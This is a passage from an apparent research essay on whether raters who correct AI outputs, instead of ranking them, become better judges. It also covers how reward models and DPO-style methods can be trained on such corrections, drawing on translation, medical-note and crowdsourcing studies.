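The label can then omit what the rater understood. If one rater finds one error in the pasta answer and another finds both, both click thumbs down and the developer records the same label. If they correct the answer instead, the developer can see the difference, because the first rater's version still contains an error.

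But correction also gives raters a reason to underreport errors, because they have to fix every error they report. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked a model's annotations of emissions tables showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. Offering bonuses to the top performers made no meaningful difference. Even slight underreporting works against the more careful labeling that correction is supposed to produce.

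Finally, the developer could spend the same money on more raters. If a correction takes three times as long as a ranking, one corrector has to be more accurate than the majority vote of three rankers. If each ranker errs independently 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, so the corrector has to be wrong less often than that. But if most raters share an error, a slower task that exposes it could be worth far more than it costs.

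### What makes a label better

A judgement can be more accurate only if there is a fact for it to match. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. As an extension of the designers, raters give the answers the designers would give if they had time to look at every case. As a source of evidence, they help the designers find out what is true, or what a community believes or prefers. As an authority, they decide the matter themselves because they represent the public. The first three columns of the table summarise Coyne's view, and the last applies it to ICAP.

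| Role | What a good label reflects | Suitable check | Should deeper understanding help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers want | The designers' own labels, or agreement between raters | Yes, if raters come to understand the designers' wishes |
| Evidence about facts | What is true | Agreement between raters | Yes |
| Evidence about preferences | What the community thinks | Neither of these | Perhaps not |
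| Authority | The decision of a representative group | Neither of these | It can't make the label more accurate |

The argument from ICAP is strongest for factual questions, such as Coyne's example of whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine. The pasta answer also turns on a fact, and a rater who works out how low pressure affects boiling water is more likely to choose the correct answer. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check for these questions, though it can't reveal an error they share.

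In the extension role, the rater has to understand what the designers want as well as the answer. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The company wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it preferred raters who agreed with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time. Coyne's example for this role is whether the designers want an excited tone or a neutral one. A rater won't learn that by correcting the physics in twenty cooking answers, but might by reading a few of the designers' own labels, although ICAP would class that reading as passive.

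Careful thought could even make the labels worse when raters stand in for a wider public. Coyne's example is the question of whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs. If the aim is to learn how ordinary users react, a rater who has spent ten minutes analysing the lyrics may no longer react like one. Disagreement between raters is also part of what the developer wants to measure, so a task that makes raters agree more hasn't necessarily improved the labels.

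Coyne assigns politically controversial questions to authority. One example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether a model should refuse to answer is a matter of democratic legitimacy. Understanding the question may make the raters' decision better informed, but it can't bring it closer to a correct answer, because on this view their decision settles the matter.

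Developers can also test whether raters' preferences last. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Consistency was low for answers they had first called only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on the clearer preferences. A developer could use the same method to find out whether people who write reasons change their minds less often. The check would be limited, because raters can be consistent for a bad reason, such as always picking the longer answer.

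Instructions often leave the role unclear. Coyne notes that OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of those qualities to apply. Some raters may then guess what the company wants while others follow their own judgement, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why raters often disagree. Coyne recommends splitting such questions up. A test of ICAP would then ask which pasta answer is more accurate, rather than which is better overall.

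### Testable predictions

ICAP and its exceptions suggest where constructive feedback tasks should improve judgement and where they shouldn't.

Correcting should improve accuracy on hard items but not on easy ones, as it did among students. Researchers could sort items in advance by how often ordinary raters get them wrong. Suppose 70 per cent of items are easy, with a 5 per cent error rate, and 30 per cent are hard, with a 40 per cent error rate. If correcting lowers the error rate on hard items to 30 per cent, the overall rate falls only from 15.5 to 12.5 per cent, so a study that reports only the average could easily miss the effect. If accuracy rises equally on easy items, the gain probably comes from raters being less careless.

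There should be no gain for arbitrary matters of taste. This extends Chi and Wylie's exception, which concerns arbitrary rules, but the reasoning is similar. If two answers differ only in whether they open with a friendly greeting, writing a paragraph about the greeting gives a rater no deeper reason to prefer either.

Raters who lack the necessary knowledge shouldn't gain either. Someone who has never heard that pressure affects boiling may replace "colder air" with another wrong explanation, such as "thinner clouds", and may feel more confident afterwards. A short test beforehand would show who knows enough. The benefit might also shrink for experts, who spot both errors at a glance. If so, correction should most help raters who know the physics but don't think of it immediately.

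Ranking and marking are both active, so ICAP also gives no reason to expect better judgements from marking, even though marking takes more effort. If accuracy rose with every increase in effort, including from ranking to marking, time and attention would explain the result better than the difference between active and constructive work.

The prediction closest to ICAP's original claim is that correcting answers should make raters better judges over a session. After correcting thirty answers, they should judge new answers better than people who spent the same time ranking, even when they aren't asked to correct the new ones. If correcting an answer only helped raters judge that same answer, that would suggest they had paid closer attention to it rather than learned.

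*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016) reports results that run against ICAP's predicted order. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues trained crowd workers to answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each trained worker did two training tasks, then answered up to five test questions.

| Training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Reading expert solutions | 61% |
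| Checking other workers' solutions | 55% |
| Solving extra questions | 54% |
| Solving questions, then seeing expert solutions | 51% |
| None | 48% |

ICAP classes reading as passive and solving a difficult question as constructive, yet the readers did best. Of the people assigned to read solutions, 39 per cent finished every task, compared with 19 per cent of those assigned to solve extra questions. If the more able or determined workers were the ones who stayed, the higher dropout rate should have favoured the group that solved questions, though those workers may also have been more tired by the test.

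In a second experiment, workers who checked their peers' solutions learned more than those who read expert ones, once the researchers had filtered out solutions by length. Doroudi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which reviewing other people's work was better training than doing more tasks. So the quality of the material seems to matter as well as the activity. A rater who sees only flawed model answers and never finds out whether a correction was right has little to learn from.

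### Separating engagement from information

Correcting an output may improve the rater's judgement, and it also gives the developer a corrected text that a ranking wouldn't provide. If a reward model learns more from corrections, either could be the reason, but only better judgement would support the argument from ICAP.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would randomly assign raters to rank or correct the same model answers to the same questions. All raters would then compare two new answers to each question, shown in random order and without their source. The answers must be new because raters in the ranking group could otherwise repeat their earlier choices. No rater should see their own correction, since people may favour text they wrote.

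The researchers would then train two reward models for each group, one on the final comparisons alone and one on everything the group had recorded. They would test all four on the same set of pairs, which experts had labelled separately. Suppose the models chose the better output this often (the numbers are invented):

| First task | Trained on the final comparison only | Trained on everything recorded |
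|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 70% | 72% |
| Correcting | 73% | 79% |

The final comparison has the same form in both groups, so the 3-point difference in the middle column comes from raters judging better after correcting, which is the effect of engagement. Adding the earlier records improves the model by 2 points for the ranking group and 6 points for the correcting group, so the information in corrections adds 4 points more than the information in rankings. Together, these effects make up the 7-point difference in the last column. If the middle column showed no difference, corrections could still be worth buying, but ICAP would not explain why.

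A third group could rank the answers and write reasons. Chi and Wylie advise that the strictest test of an activity compares it with another in the same mode, and correcting and giving reasons are both constructive. If they improve the final comparison equally, the benefit probably comes from generating something. If correcting does better, the benefit may come from looking for errors. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with equal paid time instead of equal numbers of items, and report how many people left each group.

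A limited search found no study with this full design. Participants in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* edited first and chose afterwards, but they chose between their own paragraph and an AI paragraph they had edited, so neither option was independent of their work.

The closest precedent for measuring engagement is a web search experiment in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search, with five judgements for each page. Some only gave a rating, while others also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers compared only the ratings, not the pasted sentences, with expert labels. A single worker's rating was right 80 per cent of the time with the extra task and 65 per cent without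 it. The majority rating of five workers was right 92 per cent of the time with the extra task and 84 per cent without it. Among workers who had done at least 20 tasks, the extra task raised the average time only from 27 to 29 seconds.

The extra work produced a large gain even though nobody used its product, which is the kind of effect the middle column would measure. But the gain doesn't clearly support ICAP, because pasting a passage and choosing a rating are both only active. Part of the gain may come from less cheating. Kutlu and colleagues had not screened workers by their past record, and they expected that finding a believable passage for a random answer would take as much effort as doing the task honestly. A developer whose raters already work conscientiously might see a much smaller improvement.

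In another version, a second worker saw the first one's rating and passage, confirmed or changed the rating, and wrote an explanation of the decision. These reviewers fixed 82 per cent of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. Writing an explanation is constructive, so the result fits ICAP better. However, the reviewers also had the passage the first worker had found, and the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

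## Whether correcting makes raters better judges

Correcting an output can improve a rater's judgement only if it helps the rater understand the output, and if better understanding makes the rater more accurate. Reward-model research rarely tests either assumption. Machine translation offers better evidence, because translators often correct model output and researchers have studied how they do it.

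### Marking compared with correcting

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) recruited ten native German speakers, most of them translation students. Each worked on 300 English sentences from TED talks, shown with German machine translations. They first corrected 100 translations, then marked the wrong words in 100 others. For each of the last 100, they chose either task.

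| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (α, explained below) | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Agreement of raters with their own earlier work (α) | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Sentences left untouched | 26% | 0.3% |
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.03 | 0.6 |

Correcting took about five times as long as marking. Participants also changed more than twice as many words as they marked, which makes it look as if correcting revealed more errors.

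That conclusion is premature because the untouched sentences have more than one possible explanation. If a quarter of the translations needed no change, participants needlessly altered nearly all of them when correcting. If almost every translation contained an error, participants missed many errors when marking. Kreutzer and colleagues had no independent count of errors, and participants probably did both. Participants also had no way to mark a missing word or wrong word order, so they may have noticed some errors that they couldn't record.

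Everyone corrected first and marked second, so tiredness may have reduced the number of marks. The experiment also can't show whether practice at correcting improves later judgements, because no group marked without correcting first.

When participants could choose between marking errors and correcting them, they marked 62 per cent of the sentences, although six in ten said they generally preferred correcting. Everyone received the same 100 euros, so marking paid better by the hour. Participants most often said that they corrected when a translation needed extra words or a new order, and marked when a word was wrong, because marking spared them finding a replacement. Finding the replacement is the constructive part of the task in ICAP's terms, and raters often skipped it when they could.

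Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation model separately on about 1,000 corrected sentences and about 1,000 marked ones. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23.9 to 24.6 with either kind of feedback. Random marks gave 24.1, so the participants' marks contained useful information. A fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort as all of the markings, also gave 24.1. Three bilingual raters judged 65 per cent of translations from the model trained on corrections, and 64 per cent from the model trained on markings, to be at least as good as the original model's.

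These training results are mainly of historical interest because the model was a small recurrent network, much weaker than current language models, and it learned directly from the annotated translations without a reward model. The experiment's findings about the annotators are likely to be more relevant today.

### What the agreement figures mean

Raters can agree by luck, especially if they nearly always give the same answer. Krippendorff's α corrects for this:

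α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Researchers usually measure disagreement between two numerical labels as their squared difference.

A low α can come from a narrow range of values as well as from careless raters. Suppose one rater changes 0, 20 and 40 per cent of the words in three sentences, and another changes 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The average squared difference between the raters on the same sentence is 67, and the average across all pairs of the six values is 400, so α is 1 − 67/400, or 0.83. Now suppose the first rater changes 10, 20 and 30 per cent and the second always changes 20. The raters differ by as much on each sentence as before, but α falls to 0.17 because the sentences differ much less from one another.

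Kreutzer and colleagues calculated α from the share of words each rater marked or changed in a sentence. Two raters who each change a fifth of the words agree perfectly on this measure, even if they change different words. The figure of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that correctors found the same errors.

The measure may also make markers look less reliable than they are. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators mark the same 43 translations of software texts. Agreement was 0.31 on the share of wrong words but 0.47 on which words were wrong. Each translator then marked a separate set of about 500 sentences and left between 23 and 38 per cent of them untouched, so it is normal even for professionals to leave many sentences unmarked.

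Correctors might also agree more for mundane reasons. When a phrase is clumsy, markers have to decide whether to mark one word or all of it, and they will decide differently. Correctors have to produce grammatical German, so one replacement often forces other changes, such as a new article or ending. This would bring the correctors' shares closer together even if they understood the sentence no better than the markers did.

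A richer task does not necessarily produce more reliable feedback. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, while 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. A comparison gives raters more information than a single translation, and the students found it slightly easier. But agreement between raters was almost the same, with an α of 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for ratings.

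Agreement was higher for ratings than for comparisons only after the researchers adjusted for each student's use of the scale and dropped the students who contradicted themselves most. It then reached 0.51 among the eight remaining students who gave ratings and 0.39 among the five who made comparisons. A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), gives these as the main results. But when the researchers dropped the most disputed translations instead of the least consistent students, agreement was higher for comparisons, at 0.35 against 0.32. Which task was more reliable therefore depended on how the researchers cleaned the data.

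The ratings were more useful than the comparisons for training a reward model. The model trained on ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.13 for the model trained on comparisons, and it improved the translation model slightly more. Both correlations are low, and 800 translations is a very small training set by current standards.

### Agreement without better understanding

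Raters can also agree because they started from the same suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowd workers to label excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York with any of 20 themes. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a list or already selected.

Without suggestions, all five workers on an excerpt independently chose only 8 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When those labels were already selected, all five accepted 38 per cent of them. At least three of the five workers chose 40 per cent of the labels without suggestions and between 81 and 87 per cent with them. The theme of basing decisions on data appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times when workers saw a list of suggestions.

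The workers with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on the questions Schroeder and colleagues had included to check their understanding. The suggested labels may still have been better in some cases, since the themes leave room for interpretation, but the rise in agreement is not evidence that they were.

This can't fully explain the difference between marking and correcting in the translation experiment, because participants saw a machine translation in both tasks. But it does make their agreement hard to interpret, because if every corrector accepts the same mistranslation, that shared error counts as agreement in α.

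### Over-editing and anchoring

The corrections in the translation experiment contained two kinds of failure, which affect a label in opposite ways. One is over-editing, which means changing text that was already acceptable. In one example, the model translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". "Dick" means thick in the sense of fat, so a participant rightly replaced it with "dicht", meaning dense. But they also replaced "Es war", a good translation of "It was", with the more roundabout "Es handelte sich um". Anyone who counts each change as an error will conclude that the model mistranslated "It was".

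Anchoring means keeping an error because the text on the screen suggested it. One speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The model translated this as if the looking happened today. The participant who corrected the sentence chose a better verb but wrote that the speaker studies the ocean "täglich", or daily. This made the German smoother but took it further from the original meaning. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, and suggest that such errors survive when the sentence has more obvious problems to fix.

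In another case, the model had changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the wrong name remained after correction. Participants weren't allowed to use dictionaries, but the English sentence in front of them contained the right name.

Professionals also leave errors in place. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 serious errors in machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, then had 24 professional translators correct them. One error changed "no significant differences" to "significant differences". Translators working without help fixed 44 per cent of the planted errors. In one document, none of them fixed any of the three wrong acronyms.

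Other translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong, and they fixed between 60 and 63 per cent of the errors. One set of highlights covered all 13 errors, but the translators who saw it still fixed only 60 per cent, so a rater can fail to recognise an error even when it is highlighted. Several translators complained that the highlights often marked words that weren't mistakes, which may have led them to ignore the useful highlights.

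The highlights also changed how much the translators edited, though most said the highlights hadn't influenced them. Those working into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while those working into Dutch edited about a third less. So the amount a rater changes is a poor measure of how bad the original was, since it also depends on the rater and on what the interface highlights.

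A poorer draft can lead to a poorer corrected version. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) found that translators produced poorer final texts when they started from a poorer translation system's output. However, experts in natural language processing who corrected the weakest system's output did not produce poorer texts.

Doctors face a similar task when they edit AI-written replies to patients. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (Epocrates, 2025) describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 messages, including four with factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them failed to correct the errors adequately. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

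Writing from scratch isn't a perfect remedy. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* checked 50 model-written drafts and found six that omitted something. Six doctors who wrote their own notes for the same cases left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, so many of the omissions would have happened without the draft. The one invented statement, about a splint that nobody had applied, was easier to catch, and all but the least experienced of the six doctors who edited the draft removed it.

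Omissions are harder to correct because they leave nothing on the screen to change. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, makes the same point, though it also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Correction can therefore improve a text, but the person correcting it may still miss errors, and their changes may not be a reliable record of the errors they found.

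### Reporting an error or repairing it

*Bias in the Loop*, the study of emissions tables in which people tended to underreport errors, also isolates the effect of having to correct them. All 2,784 crowd workers had to say whether each figure from the AI was right. A random half also had to enter the correct figure for any they marked wrong.

If repairing makes people examine an item more closely, this group should have been better at telling right figures from wrong ones. Its members got slightly more answers right, at 68 per cent against 66, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. Underreporting was the clearer effect. They missed more real errors but also marked fewer correct figures as wrong, and the two roughly cancelled out.

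So the requirement doesn't seem to have made workers better at recognising errors. This is evidence against the assumption that repair improves judgement, although the test was narrow. Entering a number that is already in a table takes less thought than explaining why pasta cooks more slowly in the mountains. Many of these repairs would count only as active under ICAP.

The result also seems to contradict the translation experiment, in which people changed far more words when correcting than when marking. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A translator can always find another acceptable wording and may enjoy polishing a sentence. A worker checking a table has to find the one correct figure, and can avoid the search by clicking "correct". Asking people to correct an output could therefore produce too many changes in an essay and too few in a spreadsheet.

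The workers' knowledge mattered much more than whether they had to repair the errors. They caught 82 per cent of errors in which the AI had garbled a figure, for example by confusing two digits, and about 77 per cent of those in which it had copied a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to see. Chi and Wylie's exception for people who lack the necessary concepts would apply to this last kind of error.

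### How raters read before they choose

Marking and correcting are unusual feedback tasks, so it also matters how carefully people read when they only choose between two answers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 crowd workers read during this task. The screen blurred all the text except the words under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could see what each person read and for how long. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

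Raters often stopped reading before the end of an answer, and they skipped more words towards the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. They reread some of the text in about half of the trials, most often the answer they chose, and when they reread, they usually finished on that answer. They seem to have been making a final check of a decision they had already made. Only about 18 per cent went back and forth between the two answers, although raters can also compare answers from memory.

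The best reason to expect correction to help is that a person who has to return an acceptable text has a reason to read all of it, including a final paragraph that someone choosing between two answers might skip. But stopping reading early did not clearly make labels less reliable. Raters who agreed with each other had read 58 per cent of the words on average, and those who disagreed had read 57 per cent. That could mean the endings rarely mattered, or that both raters had missed the same thing.

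Not all signs of effort went with agreement, either. People who agreed reread more, but those who disagreed moved back and forth between the answers more and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. de Langis and colleagues interpret the extra movement and time as signs of uncertainty, which seems right, since answers close in quality should take longer to compare and cause more disagreement. These results don't show that careful reading harms judgement. Overall agreement was low, with an α of 0.25, and people don't normally read by moving a mouse to uncover each word.

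Eye-tracking could show more natural reading, but the existing studies have limits. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) recorded people's eye movements as they read and chose between answers. For each prompt, the researchers selected the answers that earlier raters had placed furthest apart, and they acknowledge that closer pairs might not produce such clear effects. Those closer pairs are where a more demanding task should help most. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded gaze and mouse movements while users scored one answer or compared two. None of these three studies followed people while they corrected an answer, so whether correctors read to the end remains untested.

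### Reasons given before and after a choice

Asking raters for reasons also makes them do more than click, but Wu's experiment shows how little those reasons can reveal. The page swapped people's chosen answer for the rejected one, and they failed to notice. One person had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a different answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate". Reasons written for swapped answers did not differ in length or timing from genuine ones, so a developer couldn't have found them by looking for short or hasty explanations.

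Some people who hadn't objected to the swap still gave reasons that fit the answer they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered something about their choice. Written reasons can therefore contain information that the label lacks, but someone would have to read them closely to find it.

Wu's participants explained a choice they had already made. This encourages people to defend the choice, whereas ICAP's argument depends on them working something out. Writing the reasons first might have a different effect. Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose, but the experiment didn't test this order.

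The order of tasks can also limit anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which infers speakers' characteristics from what they say, showed human labellers the model's suggestions only after they had made their own initial judgements. The suggestions still helped. In one case, the model flagged "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian, which the labellers had missed.

Developers could do something similar by asking raters to write a short answer of their own before they see and correct the model's answer. A rater who has already written that low air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature is less likely to accept a claim about cold air. But this takes extra time and works only if the rater can answer the question.

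## What a reward model learns from a correction

Developers could have good reason to pay for corrections even if correcting doesn't make people better judges. A rater who changes "faster" to "more slowly" in the pasta answer records which word was wrong and what should replace it. The developer gets that information even if the rater thought no harder than someone who clicks thumbs down.

### How much a correction can record

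In information theory, picking one of n equally likely options carries log₂(n) bits, so a choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit. A ranking of four answers selects one of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, which gives at most log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 bits. The four answers form six pairs, but the ranking carries less than 6 bits because some comparisons follow from others. For example, a rater who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C.

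Suppose instead that an answer of 200 tokens contains one wrong token, and a rater replaces it with one of 20 plausible alternatives. Locating the error provides up to log₂(200) = 7.6 bits and choosing the replacement up to log₂(20) = 4.3 bits, or about 12 in total. One correction could therefore record as much information as twelve comparisons. Marking the wrong token without replacing it could record as much as seven or eight comparisons.

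The usable information is lower, partly because the options are rarely equally likely. For example, "the" is unlikely to be the mistake in the pasta answer. A model that can already narrow the error to 10 tokens, with 4 likely replacements for each, gains at most log₂(40) = 5.3 bits. The rater's choice also partly reflects taste rather than quality. If 4 of the 20 replacements are equally good, as "slower" and "more slowly" are, 2 of the 12 bits reflect only taste.

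Comparisons lose information in similar ways. If the reward model already predicts the rater's choice with 90 per cent accuracy, the choice carries 0.47 bits of information on average. If raters pick the worse answer at random 20 per cent of the time, each choice carries at most 0.28 bits about which answer is better. Corrections may therefore keep their advantage, but its size depends on how the developer turns them into training data.

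Suppose the model wrote "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains because the air is colder, so pasta cooks faster", and the rater changed the end to "because the air pressure is lower, so pasta cooks more slowly". The table shows four ways to train on this correction.

| Use of the correction | What training does with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Scores the corrected answer above the original | Treats every change as an improvement |
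| Token-level pairs | Favours "more slowly" over "faster" after "so pasta cooks" | Still can't tell a repair from a change of style |
| Target to imitate | Makes the whole corrected answer more likely | Most of the target is text the model had already written |
| Cost | Gives the original a penalty of four word edits | Counts words, however serious or trivial the change |

### Training on a nearly identical pair

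In a preference pair made from a correction, the corrected version is always labeled as better than the original, so the label carries no information. Everything the rater contributed is in the new text, and the reward model can learn it only from the differences between the two versions.

Let C be the corrected answer, O the original, and d = r(C) − r(O) the gap between their scores. The loss is −log σ(d), as for any preference pair, and its slope with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the model's weights is:

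∇loss = −(1 − σ(d)) × (∇r(C) − ∇r(O))

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The factor 1 − σ(d) is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The second bracket measures how differently the two scores respond to a small change in the weights, and it is usually close to zero for nearly identical texts.

Suppose a toy reward model gives every word a weight and scores an answer by adding up the weights. The words that both answers share cancel out of r(C) − r(O), which leaves the weights of "pressure", "lower", "more" and "slowly" minus those of "colder" and "faster". Training raises the weights of the four added words, lowers the weights of the two deleted ones, and leaves all other weights unchanged.

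A real reward model processes words in context, so the cancellation is only approximate. It can also learn something more useful than penalizing the word "colder", such as that cold air doesn't explain a lower boiling point. But the pair contains no evidence about whether the first half of the sentence is true or whether the answer should have been longer.

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between a better and a worse answer into three parts: what people truly prefer, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. Two independently written answers usually differ in all three. A minimal correction avoids most of the superficial and random differences, so the reward model is less likely to learn to reward length instead of quality.

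The disadvantage is a weak update. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives this for a standard reward model, whose score is r = w·h + b. Here h is the language model's internal state at the last token, and w and b are the parameters of the layer added on top. The gradient for w has size (1 − σ(d)) × ‖h(C) − h(O)‖, which is the model's error times the distance between the two internal states. If the model scores the two answers about equally, d is near 0 and the error factor is about 0.5. The size of the update is then about 5 for a pair at a distance of 10 and about 0.5 for a pair at a distance of 1.

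For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of updates that also grows with distance. Their measurements are consistent with this. Among pairs that a model had misjudged equally badly, those further apart produced larger updates. Pairs that test reasoning, which may differ by a single logical mistake, produced the smallest updates.

Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two answers, relative to a running average. Across four combinations of model and data, accuracy rose by 3 to 8 percentage points on reasoning pairs and by 1 to 2 on average. The models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the training pairs were not corrections. But a correction and its original are about as close as two answers can get, so corrections should have the same problem. Using NormBT on them would also strengthen the effect of every needless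 edit.

*DCRM* (2025) treats similarity between the two texts in a pair as an advantage, and proposes judging the pair by its reward gap relative to the distance between the texts. The two views are compatible, because a good correction makes a real difference in quality by changing a few words, but standard training gives it little weight.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has a related problem. It replaces r with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the starting model. The loss depends only on the difference in this quantity between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. For example, it would fall if the probability of the corrected answer dropped from 10 to 5 per cent and that of the original from 8 to 1 per cent. *DPO-Shift*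 (2025) reports that both probabilities often fall when the two answers are similar, and that the policy then favours other outputs.

### Giving the changed words more weight

A single score for a whole answer doesn't identify which word was wrong. Two methods from 2023 addressed this problem by treating changed and unchanged words differently. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) still describes the problem in image descriptions, where a false statement is often a small part of an otherwise accurate answer.

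Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, used notes that a model had drafted from doctor-patient conversations and doctors and scribes had then edited as part of their work. Their method, SALT, aligns the draft and the edited note word by word. If "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", training lowers the probability of "takes", "one" and "daily", and raises the probability of every word in the edited version. For a word with probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p) if the word was deleted and −log p if it was kept or added.

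The editors changed only about 6 per cent of tokens. DPO penalises the whole original, including the text the editors kept, and Yao and colleagues think this is why it did worse. With GPT-2, a very small model, word overlap with human-edited notes was 0.394 for SALT, 0.381 for plain imitation of the edited notes and 0.379 for the better of two DPO settings. These gaps are small and are weak evidence of how current models would compare.

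Yu and colleagues had people correct false statements in about 1,400 answers that a model had given about images. The answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected passages each. Their variant of DPO replaces the usual log probability of an answer with a weighted average:

(1/N) × [sum of log p over unchanged words + γ × sum of log p over changed words]

They set γ to 5, so a changed word counts five times as much as an unchanged one, and N is the total weight.

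The share of answers with a false statement fell from 74.7 to 55.5 per cent. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5 per cent, a difference of three answers in a test of 146, so the extra weight contributed little, if anything. The corrections also explain only part of the drop, because extra training on ordinary questions about images, with no corrections, had already reduced the rate to 65.1 per cent.

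A model trained on 200 corrections made false statements about as often as one trained on 2,200 ranking labels. This is possible because a correction can record more information than a ranking label. With 20 possible replacements for each corrected passage, 200 corrections could record around 5,000 bits, while 2,200 ranking labels can record at most 2,200 bits, one per comparison. However, the ranking labels came from another team's project, so the type of feedback was not the only difference.

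A recent experiment isolates the value of knowing where the error was. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a form of token-level correction, which replaces the first wrong token and lets the model continue from there. The model had to follow instructions about how to reason, such as "reason in Chinese". An editor found the first violation, replaced as little as possible, usually one or two tokens, and edited again if the model broke the instruction later.

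The untrained model followed the instructions 13 per cent of the time. Training it to imitate the complete corrected texts raised this to 40 per cent. Training it instead on only the replaced tokens, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model elsewhere, raised it to 87 per cent. Most of the gain remained without the penalty. So the same corrections can be far more useful if the developer records which words changed. However, scripts and GPT-5 made these corrections, and violations of these instructions are easy to spot. People correcting factual errors would often be unsure where the first mistake was.

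### Corrections as targets and as costs

Imitation training uses only the corrected answer, as an example of a good one. Because most of the corrected text comes from the original answer, a model can do well in training without learning to correct anything. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, had this problem when they trained a model to edit answers, using 14,461 answers that people had edited to address other raters' written comments. After imitation training alone, the model returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that copying kept the loss low because the human editors had left most of the opening words as they were.

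A correction can be turned into a cost that measures how much the text was edited, regardless of what the edits say. Edit distance, counted here in words, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The pasta correction takes four edits: inserting "pressure", replacing "colder" with "lower", replacing "faster" with "more", and inserting "slowly". Dividing by the original's 18 words gives a cost of 0.22. A reward model could learn to predict this cost for new answers and give higher scores to those with lower predicted costs.

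Edit counts let a reward model learn from answers the rater left unchanged, which count as zero edits, whereas a preference pair of two identical texts produces no update. But the edit count is a crude measure of quality. Moving "in the mountains" to the front of the sentence takes six edits, so this harmless change of style would count for more than both factual errors together. The amount of editing also varies between raters and interfaces, as it did among the professional translators who saw highlighted words.

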